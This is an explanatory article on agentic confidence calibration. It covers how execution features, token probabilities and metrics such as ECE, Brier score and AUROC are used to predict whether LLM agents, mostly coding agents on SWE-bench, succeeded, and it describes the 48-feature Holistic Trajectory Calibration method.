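# Agentic confidence calibration: predicting from the record of a run whether an LLM agent has succeeded

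## What it means to calibrate confidence in an agent's run

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool or runs code, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer. Agentic confidence calibration means using the record of this loop to estimate the probability that the agent did the task correctly. The estimates should also match actual success rates, so that about 80% of the runs that receive a score of 0.8 have succeeded. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) named the problem in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Other groups call much the same thing failure prediction or uncertainty quantification.

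Confidence calibration matters because agents fail often and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. Whoever receives an answer has to use it, check it by hand or pay for another attempt.

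### A run, its steps and its label

Take a question from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions: on what date did the American record-industry association certify Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold? An attempt might go like this (the steps are invented, the question and the wrong answer are real):

1. The agent searches the web for the album and gets back a page of links.
2. It tries to open the association's own database, and the call fails with a timeout.
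3. It retries with a news page, which mentions the certification and carries the date November 7, 2018.
4. It submits "November 7, 2018".

The correct date is October 23, 2018.

A run, or trajectory, is the full record, in order, of the text an agent produces, the actions it takes and the results it receives in one attempt at a task. A step is one cycle in which the agent produces text or an action and receives a result. Studies count steps differently, so their step counts may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues count every action the model generates, including planning and thinking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) counts each command to a text game as one step.

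An execution feature is a number computed from a run. For example, the run above has a step count of 4 and a failed-action count of 1. A calibrator is a model that learns from runs with known outcomes to turn these features into a probability of success. It estimates P(Y = 1 | the run), where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A finished run has already succeeded or failed, so the probability describes what an observer can tell from the record. In practice, it is the share of successes among runs that look alike on the chosen features. Two calibrators that use different features can therefore give the same run different scores and both be right on average.

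The label Y comes from tests or from a judge. For a coding task, a test suite can check whether the agent's patch works. For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and had it mark the agent's answer correct or incorrect. On a sample, the judge agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. If the judge's errors are mostly in one direction, the measured success rate is off by up to 5 to 10 points, and a calibrator trained on these labels also learns the judge's bias.

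### Why the last step can look confident

By step 4 the agent's context contains a page with one date on it, so the model can assign a high probability to the words "November 7, 2018". That probability is conditional on everything earlier in the run, including the wrong page, and does not measure whether the page was the right one to read. The log also has no marker where the run went wrong. The timeout in step 2 left an error message, but the misleading date in step 3 was returned as an ordinary successful result.

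Zhang and colleagues say an early error can "poison" the rest of the run. In their tests, an agent did submit this wrong date, with an average token confidence of 0.734 in its last step. For a wrong answer to a harder question, about the pitch of the last note of a German folk song, the figure was 0.973. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that confident failure happens but not how often.

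They also give a small model of the effect. Suppose a task consists of T subgoals, all of which must come out right, and subgoal t comes out right with probability p_t, independently of the others. Then

P(Y = 1) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T ≤ the smallest p_t.

If an earlier subgoal is less likely to have succeeded than the last one, the last subgoal's probability overstates the chance that the whole run succeeded. Multiplying the probabilities of four subgoals at 0.95, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95 gives 0.43 for the run, against 0.95 for the last step alone. But multiplying them this way assumes that steps are independent, and real steps depend on one another. It also assumes that no failed step can be repaired later, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, whereas agents often retry. If the news page had carried the right date, the timeout would not have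 affected the outcome.

### What a run offers as evidence

The most accessible evidence is the agent's visible behaviour, such as how many steps it took, which actions failed, and where it turned back and tried something else. Anyone with the log can find these, whichever model produced it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Log-probabilities exist only for the agent's own words, not for what the tools return. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) model a run as a chain in which the agent draws actions from its own distribution, while the observations come from the distributions of users, databases and tools. They also note that most frontier models do not consistently provide output probabilities. This limits methods such as Holistic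 Trajectory Calibration, which computes 48 features of a run and feeds them to a logistic model.

Hidden states are the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Reading them requires access to the model itself, but they may carry information that never reaches the output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that they have an advantage over token probabilities.

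Another method is to ask the agent for its probability of success, which it states in words or digits. This is called verbalized confidence. Zhang and colleagues ask once, after the final answer, for a percentage, while Hathidara has the agent write a number from 0 to 100 beside every action. The method requires almost no extra computation and works with any model, but no theory guarantees that the stated confidence matches the actual probability of success.

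Finally, someone can run the agent again on the same task and see whether the attempts agree. Each extra attempt requires a whole run, which Oh and colleagues regard as infeasible for long interactive tasks. Agreement is also harder to define for actions than for answers, because two different sequences of commands can do the same job.

### Three metrics and one constant

A good score needs two properties, and it can easily have one without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match the observed frequency of success. Discrimination means that successful runs score higher than failed ones, whatever the scale of the scores. Three metrics recur throughout this literature, and a small example shows which property each one measures.

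Suppose a calibrator scores 100 runs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those succeed. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.4, and 12 of those succeed. The base rate, the share of all runs that succeed, is 0.54.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the runs into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, with each bin weighted by its size:

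ECE = Σ (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The upper group has a success rate of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.2. The lower group has a success rate of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.4, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, and lower is better.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c of each run and its outcome Y:

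Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − Y)²

Each of the 42 successes at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and each of the 18 failures adds 0.81. At 0.4 confidence, each of the 12 successes adds 0.36 and each of the 28 failures adds 0.16. The sum is 23.8, and dividing it by the 100 runs gives a Brier score of 0.238. Here too, a lower score is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half:

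AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

There are 54 × 46 = 2,484 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher score in 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them, the failure has the higher score in 216, and the scores tie in 1,092. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (1,176 + 546) / 2,484, or about 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Now replace the calibrator with a forecaster who says 0.54 about every run and never looks at one.

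| Forecast for the 100 runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 runs, 0.4 for 40 | 0.16 | 0.238 | 0.69 |
| 0.54 for every run | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for the same 60 runs, 0.3 for the same 40 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.69 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE but cannot distinguish between runs, which the calibrator can do despite its much worse ECE. Rescaling the calibrator's two scores to 0.7 and 0.3 removes its calibration error without changing its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

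The Brier score depends on both properties. Lin and colleagues give its standard decomposition as a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating likely successes from likely failures. For the calibrator in the example, this is 0.248 + 0.028 − 0.038 = 0.238. Most of the score is the base-rate term, which is the same for any forecaster. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with p(1 − p), the score from always forecasting the base rate p.

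An agent's calibration scores can improve substantially when it learns how often it succeeds overall. Hathidara trained a small agent to state better confidences in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 across four versions of the training, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of the scored steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 0.057 would have a Brier score of about 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from the agent learning this base rate, and that evidence of discrimination has to come from AUROC and from how often the most confident steps belong to successful runs.

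ECE depends on the number of bins and on whether they have equal width or equal numbers of runs, and Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method ranks first. A wide bin can hold overconfident and underconfident runs whose errors cancel. Small samples also make ECE less reliable. The validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has 165 tasks. One run of each, divided evenly into ten bins, gives 16 or 17 runs per bin, so a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

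### When easy and hard tasks go into one pool

The scores in the last row of the table could be assigned without reading any of the runs. If the 60 runs were attempts at easy factual questions and the 40 were attempts at graduate-level science problems, someone would only need to know that agents solve about 70% of the easy set and 30% of the hard one. These scores have an ECE of 0, a Brier score well below that of the constant forecast, and an AUROC of 0.69. Within either set, however, every run gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

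Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a clearer example from real runs. The same agent attempted two repair tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each, and solved one of them nine times and the other once. If each run is scored by its task's failure rate, the AUROC for predicting failure across all 20 runs is 0.900. Within each task it is 0.500, because all ten attempts at the task have the same score.

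Larger benchmarks make this worse because a smaller share of the pairs comes from the same task. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, each run shares its task with only 9 of the 4,999 others, and tasks that the agent always solves or always fails supply no success–failure pairs of their own. In one such collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that about 0.07% of the success–failure pairs behind the pooled AUROC came from the same task. Across their collections, a score based only on how difficult each task was for the model reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but its AUROC within a task stayed at 0.500.

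Knowing the agent and the benchmark, or even just the agent, helps predict whether a run succeeded. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used outcomes from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents, and scored each attempt by the agent's estimated ability minus the task's estimated difficulty. When they gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, AUROC was 0.806. When they gave all tasks the same difficulty, so that only agent ability affected the ranking, it was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A method may therefore reach an AUROC of 0.8 on a mix of agents and benchmarks without using any information from the runs themselves.

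Confidence can also be evaluated on individual steps pooled across runs. In Hathidara's ALFWorld runs, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but steps from successful attempts made up only 5.7% of all steps because failed attempts ran longer. Scoring each step only by how early it came gave an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's stated confidence.

Knowing how hard a task is still helps in deciding whether to trust an answer and which tasks deserve more computing time. But it cannot identify the good attempt out of ten at the same task, or justify stopping one attempt and starting another. The relevant measure for those decisions is within-task AUROC, which compares successful and failed attempts at one task by one agent. It requires repeated runs, and many benchmark tests have only one run per task.

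### Three questions for any result

The features a confidence score uses determine where the method can be applied. A calibrator built on log-probabilities, for example, cannot be used with a model that does not release them. The features also suggest what the score may be tracking, since a high step count may mean that the agent is lost or only that the task is long.

How good a confidence score looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. The minimum baseline is a constant forecast at the base rate. A score based on the task alone is a harder one to beat, as is a simple count of steps or words. Hathidara found that a regression on step position and output length, with no access to the agent's stated confidence, reached AUROCs of 0.787 in ALFWorld and 0.855 in TextWorld, another text game. The agent's confidence after training on recorded runs reached only 0.681 and 0.722. The training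 would look like a clear success if it were compared only with the untrained agent, which scored 0.517 and 0.578.

A calibrator may be applied to new attempts at tasks it has already seen, new tasks from the same benchmark, a different benchmark, or a different agent's runs. If the tasks are familiar, it can base its predictions on which ones were hard before. With a new benchmark or agent, the overall success rate may change. A calibrator that learned to predict 0.7 where 70% of runs succeeded will be 40 points too high where 30% do, even if it still ranks the runs correctly.

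## Step counts, failed actions and backtracking in coding agents

Coding agents are convenient for testing how well a run's visible behaviour predicts success, because the log records each command and its output, and a test suite determines whether the run is labelled a success. Most of the tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and the issue report and has to write a patch. Two subsets are SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that human annotators checked and labelled by how long a person would need for the fix.

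### Failed runs are longer on average

The simplest execution feature is the step count. Three studies compare it between successful and failed runs, but they define a step differently. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, count one cycle of thought, action and result as one step. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, count the thought, the action and the result separately, so the same cycle can add three steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, assign a single code to each action and the environment's response to it, so the pair counts as one step.

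Bouzenia and Pradel sampled 40 runs from each of three agents, about ten of them successful. RepairAgent, which worked on bugs from the Defects4J collection, took 22 cycles on average when it succeeded and 40 when it failed. Much of this gap comes from its stopping rule. RepairAgent stops when it has a fix and otherwise continues to its limit of 40 cycles, which practically every failed run reached. OpenHands, a general coding agent with a limit of 100 cycles, also took longer when it failed, but the gap was smaller. AutoCodeRover, which submits its patch without testing it, averaged six cycles, with similar averages for successes and failures.

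Majgaonkar and colleagues compared OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on both SWE-bench subsets. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in all six comparisons, and their lengths varied more.

| Agent and benchmark | Successes: mean steps (standard deviation) | Failures: mean steps (standard deviation) | Failures longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 (47) | 80 (61) | 31.0% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 (55) | 178 (58) | 12.6% |
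| Prometheus, Lite | 87 (35) | 136 (101) | 56.6% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 (40) | 99 (81) | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 (56) | 180 (59) | 18.5% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 (74) | 221 (134) | 50.7% |

Majgaonkar and colleagues think the wide spread in step counts suggests two kinds of failure, one that ends fairly quickly and one that goes on for a very long time. A high step count can identify only the second kind. A cutoff learned from one agent would also misjudge another's runs, since SWE-agent's successes on Verified took about 50 more steps than OpenHands's failures.

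Mehtiyev and Assunção studied a much larger set of 9,374 runs by 19 agents, which combine eight frameworks with 14 language models. A framework, or scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its tools and manages its context. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

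They also report Cliff's delta for each agent, which is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. This converts directly into the AUROC of a score that simply ranks shorter runs above longer ones:

AUROC = (1 + delta) / 2

Their deltas range from 0.173 to 0.567, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.78 for the step count, with a median of 0.69.

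### Hard tasks can produce the whole gap

An AUROC of this size can come entirely from the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on each of 100 easy tasks and solves 90 of them, then takes 40 steps on each of 100 hard tasks and solves 30.

| | Steps per run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy tasks | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard tasks | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Mean steps over all tasks | | 25 | 37.5 |

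Successful runs average (90 × 20 + 30 × 40) / 120 = 25 steps, and failed runs average (10 × 20 + 70 × 40) / 80 = 37.5. Failed runs are therefore 50% longer on average, and predicting success from a lower step count gives an AUROC of 0.81 across all 200 runs. But every easy run takes 20 steps and every hard run takes 40, so step count can't distinguish successes from failures within either group, where the AUROC is 0.5.

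Real agents take more steps on harder tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured a task's difficulty by its resolution rate, the share of agents that solve it. For all 19 agents, runs tended to be longer on tasks with lower resolution rates, with rank correlations between −0.13 and −0.57. These correlations don't show whether the difficulty of the task or failure itself makes runs longer. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, so hard tasks would also have longer runs if, for example, failing agents kept going until they reached their limit. Separating the two explanations requires comparing successes and failures on the same task.

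### With the task fixed, successful runs are longer

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the mean lengths of successful and failed runs on each of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The direction reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, about 10% fewer. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%), and a difference this consistent is very unlikely to be chance (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

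Holding the task fixed meant comparing different agents, and stronger agents may simply tend to take more steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent should take more steps. Suppose one agent takes 50 steps on every task and solves 80 out of 100, while another takes 30 steps on every task and solves 40 of the same 100. The successful runs then average 43 steps and the failed runs 35, although step count again doesn't help predict which tasks either agent will solve.

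Whether a higher step count predicts success or failure depends on what else varies in the data. A calibrator trained on one agent's runs over many tasks will probably associate longer runs with failure, while one trained on many agents' runs on a few tasks may associate them with success. With only one run per agent and task, neither dataset can show whether the longer of two runs by the same agent on the same task is more likely to have failed.

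Repeated runs make it possible to compare successes and failures by the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks with everyday and professional software, which 22 models had each attempted three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model had both succeeded and failed. Lee measured how far the tools called in each run overlapped with the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task, and 0.053 higher after Lee controlled for run length. Lee did not report whether the failed runs were longer.

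Successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task can therefore differ in visible behaviour, though only slightly. The successful runs had the higher overlap in 59.8% of the combinations, compared with about half expected by chance. Part of this gap may also have a trivial explanation. In one of Lee's examples, the usual tools include the one an agent uses to declare the task finished, and a run that ends early never calls it.

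### Opening steps and validation effort

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the structure of a run predicts success more reliably than its length does. They looked at what agents did in their first ten steps and at the share of all steps that were validation, such as running tests or a script that reproduces the bug.

Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation +0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps on edits tended to solve fewer (−0.78). At one extreme, SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. At the other, an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, and both agents with that model solved more than 78%.

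The share of steps spent on validation correlated less strongly with success (+0.50). This share ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%, and the agent with the lowest share, Trae with a Doubao model, was among the best, solving 78.5% of tasks.

Each of these correlations has 19 data points, one per agent. They show that better agents tend to read first and test more, but not that an agent does so in its better runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent's habits hardly change with the size of the patch a task needs. For example, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet starts to edit at about step 9.5 whether the fix is small or large. A feature that is nearly constant for an agent cannot separate that agent's good runs from its bad ones.

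They suggest that a monitor could flag early edits and save computing time on runs that are likely to fail. This may work, since a stable average can hide differences between runs, but they did not test it on individual runs. In a pool of many agents, the opening steps could also predict success well just because they reveal which agent is running. Krsteski and Meyer found that the agent's identity is informative on its own.

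Another weakness of validation as a sign of success is that the agent often chooses or writes the tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed only a small patch to one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, and their patches compiled and passed the agents' own tests. In most cases the agents had fixed a symptom instead of the cause.

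One of these tasks was to fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib that doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent changed four files that control display, but the correct fix is three lines in the code that saves the figure. Logs like this one have no obvious signs of failure, even at the end.

### Counting failed, repeated and reversed actions

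A failed action is one that returns an error, such as a command that crashes or an edit that leaves the file with a syntax error. However, a test that fails before the fix may be a success for the agent, because it has reproduced the bug. Mehtiyev and Assunção's coding scheme therefore separates edits that cause syntax or import errors, tests that fail, and tests that crash. They do not report how often each occurs in successful and failed runs, but one of their examples shows why the distinction is useful. Two agents attempted the same one-line Django fix. One took 37 steps, made a single clean edit and succeeded, while the other took 36 steps, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

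The share of actions that fail also depends on the framework. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of framework and model on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.4, the median share of failed actions was 8.0% in the Codex framework and 17.6% in OpenCode. Codex with GPT-5.4 solved more tasks than OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.6 (78.4% against 71.4%), although a larger share of its actions failed (8.0% against 4.4%).

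An action counts as repeated if the agent takes it again with the same parameters when nothing has changed in between. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled pairs of consecutive actions by hand and found more repetition in failed runs for all three agents. Repetitions made up 11.3% of pairs in failed runs and 5.3% in successful runs for RepairAgent, 1.3% and 0.5% for OpenHands, and 7.3% and 0% for AutoCodeRover. The AutoCodeRover comparison is weak because its ten successful runs, at about six cycles each, contain only about 50 pairs. They also counted how often an agent ignored the previous result when it acted. RepairAgent did so in 6.5% of pairs in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones.

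Shu and colleagues replaced hand labels with fixed rules that a program can apply to any log. These are their rules for repetition and for edits that do not last, with the share of runs in which each pattern occurs at least once:

| Pattern | Rule | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | Ten or more searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test between them | 41.1% | 56.1% |
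| Repeated reading | Three reads of one file within ten actions, with no edit to it between them | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Repeated search | The same query twice within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Tool oscillation | Two or more cycles of reading a file, making an edit that fails or that a later edit overwrites, and reading the file again | 5.0% | 8.8% |

All four patterns are more common in failures, but they are also more common on harder tasks. Search loops, for example, occurred in 34.2% of runs on tasks that annotators had labelled easy, 49.5% on medium tasks and 67.6% on hard ones. Based on the published counts, loops would appear in about 43% of successes and 50% of failures if the chance of a loop depended only on the difficulty label. The labels thus account for about 6 points of the 15-point gap between successes and failures. The other 9 may reflect finer differences in difficulty,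 differences between agents, or something that went wrong in the run.

Shu and colleagues describe the patterns as clues for inspection and do not claim that they predict failure. They also applied the same rules to the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Search loops were still more common in failures, but repeated searches and tool oscillation were now more common in successes. A missing test at the end of a run was more common in successes on Verified but more common in failures on Pro.

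*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, using 4,000 runs from eight agent-model pairs. It represents each run as a graph of actions, where an edge back to an earlier point indicates repetition. Unsuccessful runs had larger graphs with more of these edges, but the graphs also grew more complex as tasks got harder.

### Why a repaired error can be a good sign

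An error message gives an agent information it would otherwise lack. Suppose an agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, watches it fail, edits the code and watches it pass. The failure in its log shows that the test can detect the bug, which makes the later pass more convincing. Another agent that never runs anything has no errors in its log and no evidence that its patch works, but ranking the two runs by fewest errors would put the second run first.

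The evidence suggests that the response to an error matters more than the error. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, reports that error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and at a similar rate in failed ones. However, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. (The 92% presumably refers to runs that had a signal to respond to.)

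This contrast probably overstates what a calibrator could gain. The point at which recovery becomes impossible can be identified only in hindsight, and successful runs never reach it, so they may simply have had longer to respond. A response can also be useless. In the same study, repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause made up 39% of the wasted execution.

Lee found that agents called the same failed tool again after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, so counting retries would not help to tell these runs apart. Any measure of recovery therefore has to take into account what the retry achieved. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, uses a language model to label each failure and what followed it. A recovery counts as successful only if the later action resolves the original failure or clearly gets the task past it, so an unrelated command that happens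 to work does not count.

Many runs recover from errors. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), agents wrote code to act in simulated environments, and some of that code was malformed or misused the interface. Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of the 28 planning episodes that contained such an error, and Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105. These figures show that an error does not prove failure, but they don't show how much an error lowers the chance of success, because that would require the success rates of error-free episodes. The absence of error messages does not prove success either, since some runs go wrong without producing any.

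### Backtracking remains untested

Backtracking means that an agent abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier state or tries another approach. A log may record this directly, as when the agent restores the original version of a file, but more often the program that reads the log has to infer it. Shu and colleagues label an edit as reverted when a later edit to the same file overwrites it. This rule counts second drafts that improve on the first as well as abandoned approaches. The researchers recognise this problem and judge rewrites only by comparison with another run on the same task. Even so, their rating of how stable the edits were changed in 22.1% of cases when they compared runs with a different successful run.

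Backtracking may help in some runs and hurt in others. Bouzenia and Pradel found that consecutive actions by RepairAgent changed direction more often in successful runs than in failed ones (26.1% of pairs against 16.7%), and they regard many of these changes as healthy moves between phases of work. On one bug, however, RepairAgent had a correct patch at the sixth cycle, tried to refine it, submitted an empty patch by mistake, and was still working at cycle 38. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a similar case among their 12 unsolved tasks, in which the best agent abandoned a correct fix partway through. Whether backtracking is a good sign depends on whether the agent's earlier approach was wrong, which the log does not record.

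No published test appears to isolate the effect of backtracking on success. Such a test would run one agent repeatedly on the same task and compare success rates between runs with and without backtracking. It would also need a rule to distinguish backtracking from improvements. The closest existing measures, tool oscillation and graph edges that lead back to earlier nodes, also count repetition and failed edits.

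### From an association to a probability

These studies report how often a feature occurs among runs with a given outcome, for example that 56.1% of failed runs contain a search loop. None of them produces a calibrated probability. A calibrator must estimate the chance of success given the feature, which also requires the base rate of success.

Shu and colleagues' counts allow the conversion. Of their 2,500 runs, 1,815 succeeded, a base rate of 0.726. About 1,130 runs contained a search loop, and about 746 of those succeeded, a rate of 0.66. The rate was 0.78 among runs without a loop. The table compares a forecast that uses these two rates with a constant forecast and one based on the annotators' difficulty labels. All three use success rates from the same runs they are scored on, so they have no calibration error and differ only in how well they separate successes from failures.

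| Forecast for the 2,500 runs | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.726 for every run | 0.199 | 0.500 |
| 0.66 with a search loop, 0.78 without | 0.195 | 0.575 |
| 0.85 for easy tasks, 0.69 for medium, 0.40 for hard | 0.183 | 0.653 |

The most stable warning sign in the study improves the Brier score by 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the difficulty labels, which don't require looking at the run.

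The probabilities also depend on the benchmark. They would be too high on a benchmark with a lower base rate, and the frequency of search loops also differs, from 45.2% of runs on Verified to 65.0% on Pro.

A weak feature may still be useful when combined with others. Testing this requires fitting a calibrator to labelled runs and scoring it on runs it has not seen. Holistic Trajectory Calibration does this with features of a run's structure and its token probabilities.

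## Holistic Trajectory Calibration: 48 features and a logistic model

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) uses logistic regression to combine 48 features, 43 from token probabilities and five from counts of steps and tokens. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research released the method in January 2026. It is also in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, where the abstract describes the same method.

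### What the calibrator has to learn

For each step, HTC starts from the agent's action, its result, and the log-probability the model gave to each token of the action. In most of the experiments, the agents ran in smolagents, a framework in which agents call tools by writing Python code, so many of the tokens are code.

The aim is a function F that gives each run a score between 0 and 1 such that

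E[Y | F(run) = c] ≈ c for every c.

A constant forecast at the base rate would satisfy this, so the training objective has to do the rest:

minimise (1/N) × Σ loss(Yᵢ, F(runᵢ)) + λ × R(F)

The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises expected loss by stating the true probability. Logistic regression normally uses log loss, which is −log c for a success and −log(1 − c) for a failure. If some runs are recognisably more likely to succeed than others, a forecaster who separates them gets a lower loss than one who always predicts the base rate. R is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength.

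### Summarising a single step

One run may have three steps and another thirty, but logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every run. HTC therefore summarises the tokens within each step and then summarises the steps.

Suppose a step has n tokens with positive confidence values r₁ to rₙ. The entropy formula uses each token's share of the step's total confidence, πᵢ = rᵢ / Σr. The table compares two invented steps of four tokens. In one, the model had high confidence in three tokens and very low confidence in the fourth. In the other, it had moderate confidence in all four.

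| Summary of the step | Formula | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | Σr / n | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy, H | −Σ π × ln π | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Concentration, κ | largest r / μ | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Spread, ρ | standard deviation of r / μ | 0.49 | 0 |
| Skewness | mean of ((r − μ) / standard deviation)³ | −1.15 | 0 |

The two steps have the same mean token confidence but differ in the other four summaries. Those summaries may be useful when a single doubtful token, such as the day in a date, matters more than the rest.

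HTC also computes each step's mean top-1 confidence, x, and mean top-k confidence, y. Judging by the names, top-1 confidence is the probability of the most likely token at each position, and top-k confidence is an average over the k most likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't give a formula for either, and top-k confidence behaves differently depending on whether probabilities or log-probabilities are averaged. The five most likely tokens usually share nearly all the probability, so their average probability stays close to 0.2 whether or not the model is sure. Their average log-probability falls as the model becomes surer, because the alternatives become less likely. Logistic regression can find a suitable weight for either version, but a calibrator trained on one would be unreliable if given the other.

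### Comparing steps: the four families

A run of S steps gives HTC S values of each summary, which it compares and averages to get four families of features. The change in confidence from one step to the next is Δxₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ.

| Family | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the changes Δx, and their trend (last change minus first change); the same five for top-k confidence; mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the differences between neighbouring tokens; standard deviation divided by mean, across steps, for H, κ and ρ; net changes x_S − x₁ and y_S − y₁ |
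| Position | 14 | H, κ, ρ (twice), skewness, x and y for the first step, and the same seven for the last step |
| Stability | 10 | Mean and standard deviation across steps of H, κ, ρ (twice) and skewness |
| Structure | 5 | S / 10; number of tokens in the first step and in the last step; mean and standard deviation of tokens per step |

A three-step run might have mean top-1 confidences of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.95, perhaps because the agent struggled in the middle and then found a page with an answer. In another run, confidence might rise steadily from 0.90 to 0.925 and then 0.95.

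| Feature | Run with a dip | Steady run |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between steps | −0.20, +0.25 | +0.025, +0.025 |
| Mean change | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Standard deviation of changes | 0.225 | 0 |
| Largest change | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Smallest change (here, the largest fall) | −0.20 | 0.025 |
| Trend | 0.45 | 0 |
| Net change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Last-step confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Normalised step count, S / 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

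Both runs have the same last-step confidence, net change and mean change. Only the features that depend on the path between the first and last steps differ. The agent may have been guessing in step 2, or it may have recognised a problem and solved it, so the model learns from the training data whether the dip is a bad sign.

HTC records undefined features as 0, which causes a small difficulty with very short runs. A one-step run has no changes in confidence between steps, so the features that measure those changes are 0, as they are for a long run whose confidence never changed. Only the step count and other features can distinguish the two.

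The position features also depend on what counts as the last step. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* rebuilt HTC as a baseline for agents that finish with a separate "submit" command, and excluded that command. The agent has already produced its solution by then, so the probability of the word "submit" depends more on the protocol than on whether the solution is correct. Including the command would change the values of all the last-step features.

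### Attention, entropy and duplicated features

Twelve of the 48 features have "attention" in their names, but HTC computes them all from token confidences, using the formulas for H, κ and ρ above. It does not use attention weights, which in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one.

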